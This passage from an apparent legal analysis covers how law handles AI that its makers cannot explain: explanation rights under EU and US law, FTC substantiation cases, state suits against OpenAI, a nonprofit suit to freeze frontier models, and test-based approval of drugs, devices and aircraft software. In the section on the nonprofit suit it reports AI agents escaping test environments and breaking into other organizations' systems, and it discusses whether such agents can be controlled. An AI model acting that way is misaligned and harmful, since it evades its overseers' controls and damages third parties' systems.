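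The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) closed this gap in December 2023. Banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's SCHUFA score was too low. The court held that calculating a score that plays such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision. It left the German court to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring fell within one of the exceptions, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains. A company that sells AI-generated scores may therefore owe an explanation to people who were never its customers.

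The CJEU said much more about the explanation itself in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

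An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law by not giving CK meaningful information, or at least by not adequately explaining why it could not. The company then sent nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. This time the court appointed an expert, who thought the company should give her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to list its scores from the six months before and after hers.

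The CJEU set a different standard. A person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because she could not understand either well enough to contest the decision. For the same reason, a bank could not comply just by publishing every weight of its neural network.

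The judges also held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. The 2019 ruling had seemed to let a company say why it could not provide the information, but after the 2025 judgment, complexity is not an acceptable reason. Companies that breach these rights can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "actually applied" probably require the company to say truthfully which data it used, how it used them, and what difference they made, but not to explain the network's internal process, which no bank could do faithfully for a large neural network. The court suggested that, for credit profiling, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company can produce that counterfactual without knowing anything about the internal process.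 The wording does rule out a convenient but inaccurate explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" looks like one.

If a company believes that explaining a decision would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the EU Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. This procedure does not address systems that the company cannot explain, though the judge could still appoint an expert to run the model with different data.

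### Which explanation would satisfy which law

The refused applicant's three explanations do differently under the two systems.

| Explanation | US adverse action notice | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Points-based score: "card balances, length of credit history, income" | Yes, since the lender used an accepted method | Probably, if the lender also explains in plain words how it used the data |
| Attribution: "mainly card balances, then income" | Yes, if the lender can show that these inputs drove the estimate | Probably, on the same two conditions |
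| Counterfactual: "with an income of $41,000 you would have been approved" | Doubtful, because it leaves out card balances | Possibly, since the court suggested that this kind of information may be enough |

American law requires the lender to state the factors that counted most, while European law requires an explanation that lets the person understand the decision and contest it. The counterfactual is arguably the most useful of the three to the applicant, because she can see how close she was to approval. It would probably fail as a US notice, because it omits her card balances, which were at least as important as her income, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. Under the GDPR, too, a cautious lender would give her more than one counterfactual, since she could not learn from the one about income that paying off her cards would also have worked.

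SHAP has some support in the American rules. It compares an applicant with others factor by factor, which resembles the two methods that the commentary accepts for points-based scores, and the commentary allows any other method that gives substantially similar results. But those methods assume that each factor has its own score, and in a neural network the effect of one factor depends on the others. The lender would have to test the network itself to show that its method identifies the factors that affected the decision. To address both laws, a lender could send the attribution, two or three counterfactuals and a short description of the data. It can produce all of these for a model that it cannot explain.

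### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. A person can ask the company or authority that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits.

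Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision. If a bank employee considers an AI recommendation and then refuses a loan, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the bank would still have to give the applicant an explanation under the AI Act. The bank could describe the system's role without explaining the network's internal workings, for example by saying that the system estimated a 12 percent chance of default and that the employee gave this more weight than anything else. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It may add little in consumer lending, because a new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation of automated credit checks from November 20, 2026.

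It is not entirely clear when people can first use Article 86. The article is not in the chapter of the AI Act that legislators postponed, so it appears to have applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Companies will argue that nobody has a claim before then, and they are probably right.

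### Colorado and California

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. Its 2024 act would have required companies to state the principal reasons for an unfavorable decision, including how and how much an AI system contributed. The legislature delayed the act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. After an unfavorable decision on matters such as a loan, a job or a home, a company will have to describe in plain language the decision and the automated system's role in it. The person will also be able to correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision.

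The new wording is easier to comply with for a company that cannot explain its model. The company can usually say what part the system played, for example that the system ranked the applicants and the company interviewed only the top 20. Stating the principal reasons for the ranking would have been harder.

California's privacy agency issued rules that took effect in January 2026, but companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those on jobs and housing, in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A person can ask for information about the system's logic and how the company used its output to make a decision about them. Unlike in the EU, the company may leave out trade secrets without first showing them to an authority. California's privacy law also exempts personal data covered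 by federal financial privacy law, so most people turned down by a bank will still depend on the federal adverse action notice.

### When a public body uses the system

Constitutional or administrative law often requires public bodies to give people reasons for their decisions, whether or not a statute mentions algorithms. People arguing about black boxes regularly cite three well-known cases, but none was mainly about a system its own maker could not explain.

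In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a Texas school district used a statistical program to rate teachers by how much their students' test scores had improved, and used the ratings to decide whom to dismiss. SAS, which sold the program, treated its formulas and code as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a rating. Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their ratings. He noted that anything from a typing mistake to an error in the code could make a rating wrong.

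The problem in Houston was secrecy. SAS knew its formulas and could run them again. Judge Smith did not think the Constitution required the company to reveal them. In his view, the remedy was for the district to end its policy of dismissing people based on secret scores. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

The judge's test was whether a teacher could check her score, not whether anyone could explain it. If a district used a neural network and disclosed all of it, a teacher's expert could repeat the calculation and confirm that the data and arithmetic were right, but the teacher still would not know why the network had rated her so low. It is uncertain whether this disclosure would be enough, because repeating the calculation shows only that the system worked as built, and the teacher may want to argue that it was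 built badly.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) was also about secrecy, but the person affected by the decision lost. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing that COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, had rated him a high risk. Its maker, Northpointe, would not disclose how the program weighted the factors it used. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because its calculation was secret.

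Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its method, and barred judges from treating the score as the deciding factor. Northpointe said the scores were weighted combinations of a person's answers and record, so a court could have obtained the whole formula if it had insisted. The results in Houston and Wisconsin seem to differ mostly because the teachers could lose their jobs over a score, while Loomis's judge had treated the score as one consideration among several.

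Of the three technologies, only facial recognition is inexplicable in the way modern AI is. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the police's use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by in Cardiff with a watchlist. England's Court of Appeal ruled for him, partly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras.

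Another ground concerned bias. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes, but the police had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not release details of the faces used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought this refusal understandable, but it did not excuse the police, who could not pass their duty on to a supplier.

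The breach in *Bridges* came from secrecy and a failure to test. The police could have counted the network's mistakes for each group without knowing how it recognized a face. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, did this for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference between groups at stricter settings, but at looser ones the software wrongly matched Black people more often.

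## Consumer protection law and claims about systems their makers do not understand

South Wales Police had to test their facial recognition software themselves, regardless of what its manufacturer told them. A company that sells AI to the public has a related duty to have evidence for its advertising claims before it makes them. A developer that cannot explain its system can often meet this duty by testing. But testing may be unable to prove some common claims, such as that a system is safe or will never do a certain thing.

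### Deception, unfairness and substantiation

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or knew the statement was false. A developer therefore gains little by showing that it sincerely trusted a model it did not understand.

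A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A company can act unfairly without advertising. If the triage company knew about the wrong answers and refused to add its rule for chest pain, the FTC could argue that patients cannot recognize the bad advice and that the rule would prevent most of the harm for $300,000 a year.

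Substantiation means having evidence for a claim when making it. Since 1972 the FTC has reasoned that an objective claim about a product implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. A company without one has deceived its customers, even if the claim later turns out to be true. How much evidence it needs depends on factors such as the type of product, the cost of getting the evidence, the harm if the claim is false, and what experts in the field would consider enough. Health claims usually need scientific tests. Vague praise, such as "the friendliest assistant you'll ever meet", needs no evidence because nobody could test it.

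The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices has a similar rule. National courts or authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company does not produce enough.

### Which claims testing can support

The triage company could make many claims about its assistant, and they need very different evidence.

| Claim | Can testing support it? |
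|---|---|
| "Gives the right advice in 99.6 percent of heart attacks" | Yes, but not with the 1,000 replays, which all used one man's words |
| "As accurate as a triage nurse" | Yes, if the company tests both on the same patients |
| "Unbiased" | In part: tests can compare error rates, but only for the groups and kinds of error that the testers chose |
| "Safe" | Only if the company makes clear what it means, such as a rate of dangerous advice |
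| "Will not tell a heart attack patient to rest" | No, if the advice comes from the model |
| "We know why it gives each answer" | No: this would require faithful explanations |

Suppose the company corrects the fault and then tries 10,000 varied descriptions of heart attacks without getting one dangerous answer. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if 50,000 heart attack patients used the assistant, about 15 would get dangerous advice. The tests would support a claim that such errors are rare, but not a claim that they will never happen.

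To support "will not", the company would have to show that no possible message could lead the model to this answer, which nobody can do for a large neural network. The company could also use ordinary code instead of the model for this decision. For example, a few lines of code could display advice to call an ambulance when a patient ticks a box for chest pain. An engineer can read that code, so the company can promise what happens after the box is ticked without understanding the model. It still can't promise what happens to patients who don't tick the box.

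The claim that a system "understands your symptoms like a doctor" is less of a problem than it sounds. Most customers would probably take it as a claim about the quality of the advice, not about what happens inside a network, so a good comparison with doctors might support it. Many advertising disputes about AI have nothing to do with understanding. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge in California let customers proceed with part of a proposed class action over how much use they got from the most expensive Claude subscriptions, which anyone can determine by counting.

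Explanations can themselves mislead. DLA Piper's *Explainability, misrepresentation, and the commercialization of artificial intelligence* (2024) recommends them as protection against claims for negligent misrepresentation, in which a person reasonably relies on a careless, untrue statement and suffers a loss. The law firm reasons that a user who sees how a chatbot reached an answer can judge whether to rely on it, and suggests that a basic chain of logic might be enough, "even if by analogy". But the explanation is also a statement by the company. If the assistant told the man that it had considered his age and blood pressure when these had made no difference, the company would have misled him a second time. DLA Piper makes reliability a condition when discussing tools that show where a figure in a business report came from, but reliability is easy to check for a figure in a database and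 hard to check for a language model's advice.

### The Commission's warning and its cases

A February 2023 blog post by the FTC's staff, *Keep your AI claims in check*, told companies to learn about the reasonably foreseeable risks of an AI product before selling it. It also said that if the product failed or gave biased results, they could not avoid responsibility by calling the technology a "black box" that they could not understand or did not know how to test.

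The post was staff advice and never bound anyone. Under new leadership, the FTC removed several other posts about AI from its website in 2025. That December it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, because it no longer thought the complaint had shown a violation. The agency is now less willing to act against a tool merely because people might misuse it. But the warning about black boxes mostly applied the older rule on substantiation, which the FTC still enforces.

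Workado advertised that its tool could tell AI writing from human writing with 98 percent accuracy. The FTC alleged that independent tests on general-purpose text had found an accuracy of 53 percent, little better than guessing, and that the company had trained the model only for academic writing. The order, which became final in August 2025, prohibits the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence and notify customers. The FTC did not need to know why the tool misjudged any particular essay in order to show that the claim was unsupported.

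IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this and had trained the software on the faces of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised. Under a settlement announced in December 2024, the company may make claims about accuracy across groups only if it has competent and reliable testing, but the FTC did not ask it to explain how the software recognizes a face.

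In 2023 the FTC brought an unfairness case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy and that employees had followed, searched or accused innocent customers because of false matches. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years and to delete the photos and any algorithms developed from them.

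The FTC had ordered a similar deletion in 2021, when Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, trained facial recognition models on customers' pictures without proper consent. Both orders were meant to stop companies from keeping what they had made from data they should not have had or used, not to punish them for being unable to explain their models. But inexplicability makes the remedy harsher. A company can delete one customer's photos from a database, but it usually cannot find and remove everything a network learned from them, so it has to delete the whole model.

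The agency may soon have to apply these rules to the leading developers. It confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). In October it reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

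### The states' suits against OpenAI

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, but state attorneys general can enforce their own states' consumer protection statutes. Florida was the first state to use one against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. A company that knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive can owe up to $10,000 for each violation.

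Florida's central allegation is that ChatGPT did not behave as OpenAI told the public it would. OpenAI called safety "core to our mission", assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and encouraged people on social media to use it for their health care. The state cites suicides, shootings and a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which two people sent a chatbot very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Florida has to show that OpenAI's advertising would lead a reasonable person to expect something better, but it does not have to explain why the two answers differed.

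A broad statement like "core to our mission" may be too vague to be deceptive. More precisely, Florida alleges that OpenAI claimed to test its models adequately, but moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and gave it one week of safety testing instead of months. OpenAI's records could confirm or refute this allegation because it concerns what people at the company did.

Florida also complains that advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI can answer that the product itself carries warnings, which helped it in *Walters*. But the question in *Walters* was whether one journalist had taken an output as fact. In a deception case, a court considers the overall impression an advertisement makes, and a warning that people see only after signing up may come too late to correct that impression.

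Eight more states sued on October 14, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust when the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of lying, saying it "claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice".

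OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". It said it would keep adding safeguards and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. This would be a reasonable start to a defense against negligence, which depends on how much care the company took, but it is a less complete answer to a charge of deception. The protections are good evidence for the claim if parents understood "safe" to mean that OpenAI had taken sensible precautions. But if they understood it to mean that the chatbot would not coach a child toward suicide, OpenAI needed evidence of that, and a developer that cannot rule out such an answer would have had trouble getting that evidence.

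Several of the states' requests go beyond advertising. Some states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). In September, Florida had asked for a temporary order to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Its attorney general argued that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told Reuters it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until more safeguards were in place.

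According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Florida originally requested an order to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. A finding of deception would justify that order but not an order to stop building models, because OpenAI could end the deception by changing its advertisements. To stop development, a state has to prove that the development itself is unfair or a public nuisance, which is much harder.

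### The suit to stop more capable models

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an injunction barring each defendant from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best system on that day. They also want the court to stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

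The plaintiffs argue that the companies cannot control their systems because they do not fully understand them. The plaintiffs also argue that developing and selling dangerous systems one cannot control is an unlawful or unfair business practice, and that a court should stop it. Bot Mutiny reports that, as of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Meta declined to comment.

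The companies will find it hard to deny the complaint's premise that they do not fully understand these "black boxes", because Amodei and OpenAI have both published similar statements.

### From not understanding to not controlling

The plaintiffs then allege that the companies cannot protect the public, especially because they do not sufficiently understand how their systems work internally, and that no reliable method of control exists. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, objects that companies may be able to exercise meaningful control over systems they do not fully understand. He points out that people cannot predict aircraft, medicines or financial markets with complete certainty either, yet society permits them because it can assess, limit and monitor the risks. On this view, the court should ask whether the available controls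 are adequate for the likelihood and severity of the harm.

The objection is logically right. The triage company could control most of its assistant's dangerous advice with one rule, and OpenAI could suppress talk of goblins with one instruction. But both controls target behavior that someone had already noticed. Controlling an agent that can search for ways around its restrictions is a different problem. In 2026, agents left their test environments and entered other organizations' systems, which gives the plaintiffs more direct evidence on this point than the black box allegation does.

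Those incidents show that particular controls failed, however well the companies understand their models. A reliable method of control may still exist. For example, an engineer may have left open a network connection that another engineer can close. The companies' inability to explain their models matters more when they promise that such incidents will not happen again. A company that cannot say why its agents attacked somebody may be able to show that its new barriers stopped the agents it tested, but it has less basis for saying that they will stop a more capable model. The plaintiffs therefore have good grounds for doubting the companies' control over future systems, but weaker grounds for saying that the companies have no control over present ones.

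### From not controlling to an unlawful practice

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law, so a plaintiff can use this statute to enforce many others.

According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks
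- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developers could lose control of

Hacking is the easiest practice to connect to an existing prohibition. However, criminal laws against it generally require that someone acted knowingly, and it may be hard to find such a person when an AI agent chose the target. California has no statute against building AI that surpasses people or letting an AI system improve itself, so the plaintiffs have to rely on broader rules for these practices.

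One of those rules is public nuisance, which covers conduct that substantially and unreasonably endangers a community's health or interferes with its use of property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege both kinds of harm and treat computer systems as the property. Past intrusions partly fit this description, although most of the people affected so far have been the owners of particular systems. The catastrophe the plaintiffs most want to prevent has not happened, and courts are reluctant to stop a future nuisance unless the harm is quite likely.

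As evidence of the risk, the plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders. Amodei has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. That would be an alarming chance of so serious a harm, but it is one man's estimate for the future of AI in general. A judge cannot tell from it how likely Google's next model is to injure anyone, or how much an injunction against five companies would reduce the danger. The statement is better evidence that Anthropic knew of a serious risk than of how large the risk is.

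Alternatively, the court could find the practices unfair. California's appellate courts disagree about what "unfair" means in suits that are not between competitors. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of the practice, some require a conflict with a policy stated in existing law, and some borrow the FTC's test. Under the first or third test, the judge would have to compare the benefits of better models with a disputed chance of disaster. The companies could not prove their systems safe by explaining them, but the plaintiffs would have to prove the practice unfair, so a lack of knowledge on both sides would favor the companies.

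### Standing and the limits of a judge's role

Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' organization had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. Irreplaceable Education Fund, which says it gave up other projects, may have a better claim than The Alliance for Secure AI, which would presumably have worked on AI risks anyway. Federal courts are stricter about diverted resources, which may be one reason the plaintiffs chose a state court.

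Whether a judge should decide this at all is a harder question. Hetzscholdt finds the plaintiffs' evidence of safety problems substantial, but he does not treat it as proof that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology. California judges can decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to set complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court refused for this reason to supervise nursing home staffing, which was a matter for the state's health department. Limiting AI's capabilities looks like a larger intrusion on policy than monitoring nurses' hours.

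The plaintiffs can reply that nursing homes had a regulator and frontier AI has no equivalent. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September that asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but it has no mandatory timeline or penalties. Still, the lack of a regulator does not by itself give a court the power to act as one. Legislatures can create a regulator, and a judge may well think they should.

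Even a willing judge would have trouble writing the order, because companies need to know what an injunction forbids and "more capable" has no agreed measure. A model might be better at medicine but no better at hacking. If the triage company's supplier trained a model that missed fewer heart attacks, the order could keep patients on the old one. The order would also leave in use the systems that the plaintiffs say nobody can control, and it would not bind developers outside the suit. The defendants could not easily settle by agreeing to pause together, because according to Bot Mutiny another lawsuit already accuses four AI companies, three of them defendants here, of illegally agreeing to slow down.

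A narrower order would avoid many of these difficulties. The court could, for example, prohibit a company from running agents with hacking abilities on any system connected to the internet until outside testers had checked the barriers. This order would be tied to past intrusions, and the testers could check compliance without an explanation of why the agents had attacked anyone.

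## Approving products on test results instead of understanding

Regulators have long approved medicines on evidence that they work and are safe enough, even when nobody knows how they work. Regulators treat medical devices that use machine learning in much the same way. Aviation regulators usually want to understand how a design works, and they are still deciding what evidence to accept instead for neural networks.

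### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. These investigations are usually trials that compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. The company must also show that it can make every batch to the same standard, but it does not have to show how the drug produces its effect.

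FDA regulations require a drug's label to summarize what scientists know about how the drug works, or to state that the mechanism is unknown. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, but according to its label, how it stabilizes mood is unknown. The label of levetiracetam, a common epilepsy drug, also lists its precise mechanism as unknown, though it names a protein in nerve cells that may play a part.

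Trials find common side effects much more reliably than rare ones. An international guideline that the FDA follows recommends that about 1,500 people take a drug intended for long-term use before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. If none of those 100 has a particular serious reaction, then according to the guideline it is reasonably certain that no more than 3 percent of patients would have it within a year. Rarer reactions often appear only after approval, so manufacturers must keep reporting them, and the FDA can require new warnings or withdraw the drug.

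### Machine learning in medical devices

The triage assistant would probably count as a medical device in the United States, because it tells patients what to do about their symptoms. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans.

Under a 2016 statute, certain software that advises health professionals is not a device, and so does not need FDA review, if those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A developer whose software cannot provide such a basis has to go through the FDA. The triage company cannot use this exemption because its assistant advises patients.

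The FDA's approach to transparency allows for models that nobody can explain. The principles it published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024 define transparency as communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. In January 2025, the FDA issued a 67-page draft on managing AI devices (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It later put the final version on its B-list, which is for guidance it will finish if resources permit. Companies do not have to follow FDA guidance, but ignoring it is risky because it describes what reviewers expect to see.

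According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to describe the model's architecture, test the model on representative groups of patients, deal with bias early and monitor performance after release. A developer can describe the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections, without being able to explain any output.

Updates are a particular problem for these devices because retraining can change a network's behavior in ways that nobody can work out by comparing the old and new weights. In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", which *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains. In such a plan, the developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make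 those changes without a new application each time.

The triage company's plan might allow it to retrain the assistant every three months on new descriptions of chest pain. The company would release a new version only if it missed no more heart attacks than the old one on a fixed set of tests. The company would probably need a new application to offer the assistant for children, because that would be a new use.

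Monitoring matters because a model's accuracy can decline when its patient population changes or patients describe their symptoms differently. The developer can detect this by comparing the assistant's advice with later diagnoses. From January 20, 2027, European machinery law also requires manufacturers of machines with "self-evolving" behavior to make sure that the machines log safety-related decisions and that people can always intervene, according to Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026).

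### Recalls before anyone knows the cause

Regulators can also remove a product from use because of its record alone. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court considered a case about wheels that broke on GM pickup trucks. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of parts fail in normal operation, which includes foreseeable misuse by owners. The government can rely "exclusively on the performance record" without identifying an engineering fault.

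Takata's airbags led to a far larger recall. Some inflators exploded in crashes and sprayed metal fragments at the people in the car. In May 2015, under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Takata declared inflators in an estimated 34 million US vehicles defective, although investigators had not yet established the root cause. Regulators could already see that older inflators in hot, humid places were the most dangerous, so they gave those cars priority. In February 2016, researchers working for a group of carmakers reported that heat and moisture had degraded the propellant.

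Because replacements began before the cause was known, some owners received new inflators of the same basic design, which carmakers later had to replace again. An AI developer could make the same mistake by replacing a faulty model with a retrained one that has the same weakness. But waiting for an explanation would have left the worst inflators in cars for longer.

The FDA can similarly order a company to stop distributing a medical device if there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. If the triage assistant kept telling heart attack patients to rest, the FDA could issue such an order without waiting for anyone to explain what had happened inside the network.

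### Why aircraft software is different

A drug that seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000 may still be worth taking if the disease is bad enough. Regulators want system failures that could destroy a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate such a low failure rate by flying prototypes. Regulators therefore examine how engineers designed the system and checked their work.

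Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software, engineers start from written requirements. One requirement might be that a warning must sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. The engineers divide this into more detailed requirements, write code for each, and record which code implements which requirement. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to its code, and any piece of code to the requirement that explains why it is there.

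The engineers also base their tests on the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. If the tests never run some lines, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the lines may do something that nobody asked for. The more harm a failure could cause, the more thorough these checks must be.

This method does not work for neural networks. Suppose a network finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera. Engineers can require it to find a runway from three kilometers away, but they cannot point to the weights that implement the requirement, because training adjusted all the weights together. Nor can they write detailed requirements for what every runway looks like in rain, at dusk or under snow, so the training pictures have to take the place of those requirements. Measuring how much code the tests run is also nearly useless, because the software performs the same multiplications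 for every picture. A test on one picture may run almost every line without showing how the network will handle a different picture.

In a concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a method called learning assurance. EASA accepts that existing methods are not suited to machine learning and shifts much of the checking to the data, the training and the finished model. Developers still write requirements for the whole system. They also define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data are correct, complete and representative of those conditions. They must then show that the trained network performs well enough on new data and remains reliable in all foreseeable conditions.

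Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a report written with the company Daedalean, uses a W instead. The W adds steps for managing the data, training the model, and verifying the model twice, once after training and again after engineers convert it into the form that will run on the aircraft. EASA has also managed research into how an applicant could prove that its data are representative and that its model will generalize to new conditions.

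EASA still wants developers, certifiers and accident investigators to have detailed information about how a system produces its results, and it wants the system to record data for them. But it seeks to open the black box only "as much as practicable" and expects additional safety measures where too much risk remains. For the runway camera, one such measure might be ordinary software that rejects the network's answer if it conflicts with the aircraft's satellite position.

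At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in components that need either of the two highest levels of assurance, which are for failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous. The highest level it will accept is lower still for unsupervised learning, which uses training data that are not labeled with the right answers.

The rules are not final. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover systems that assist people or work with them, and that EASA will address generative AI later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was still moving toward such requirements in September.

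### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a regulator will approve the triage assistant only if the company shows that it gives dangerous advice to fewer than 1 in 10,000 heart attack patients. The company runs n independent tests and finds no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

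(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. A computer can run that many conversations quickly, but for aircraft the same calculation soon leads to an impossible amount of testing. Regulators set the following targets for whole systems, including backups.

| Consequence of failure | Target | Clean hours needed | Time on 100 simulators running nonstop |
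|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 30 million | 34 years |
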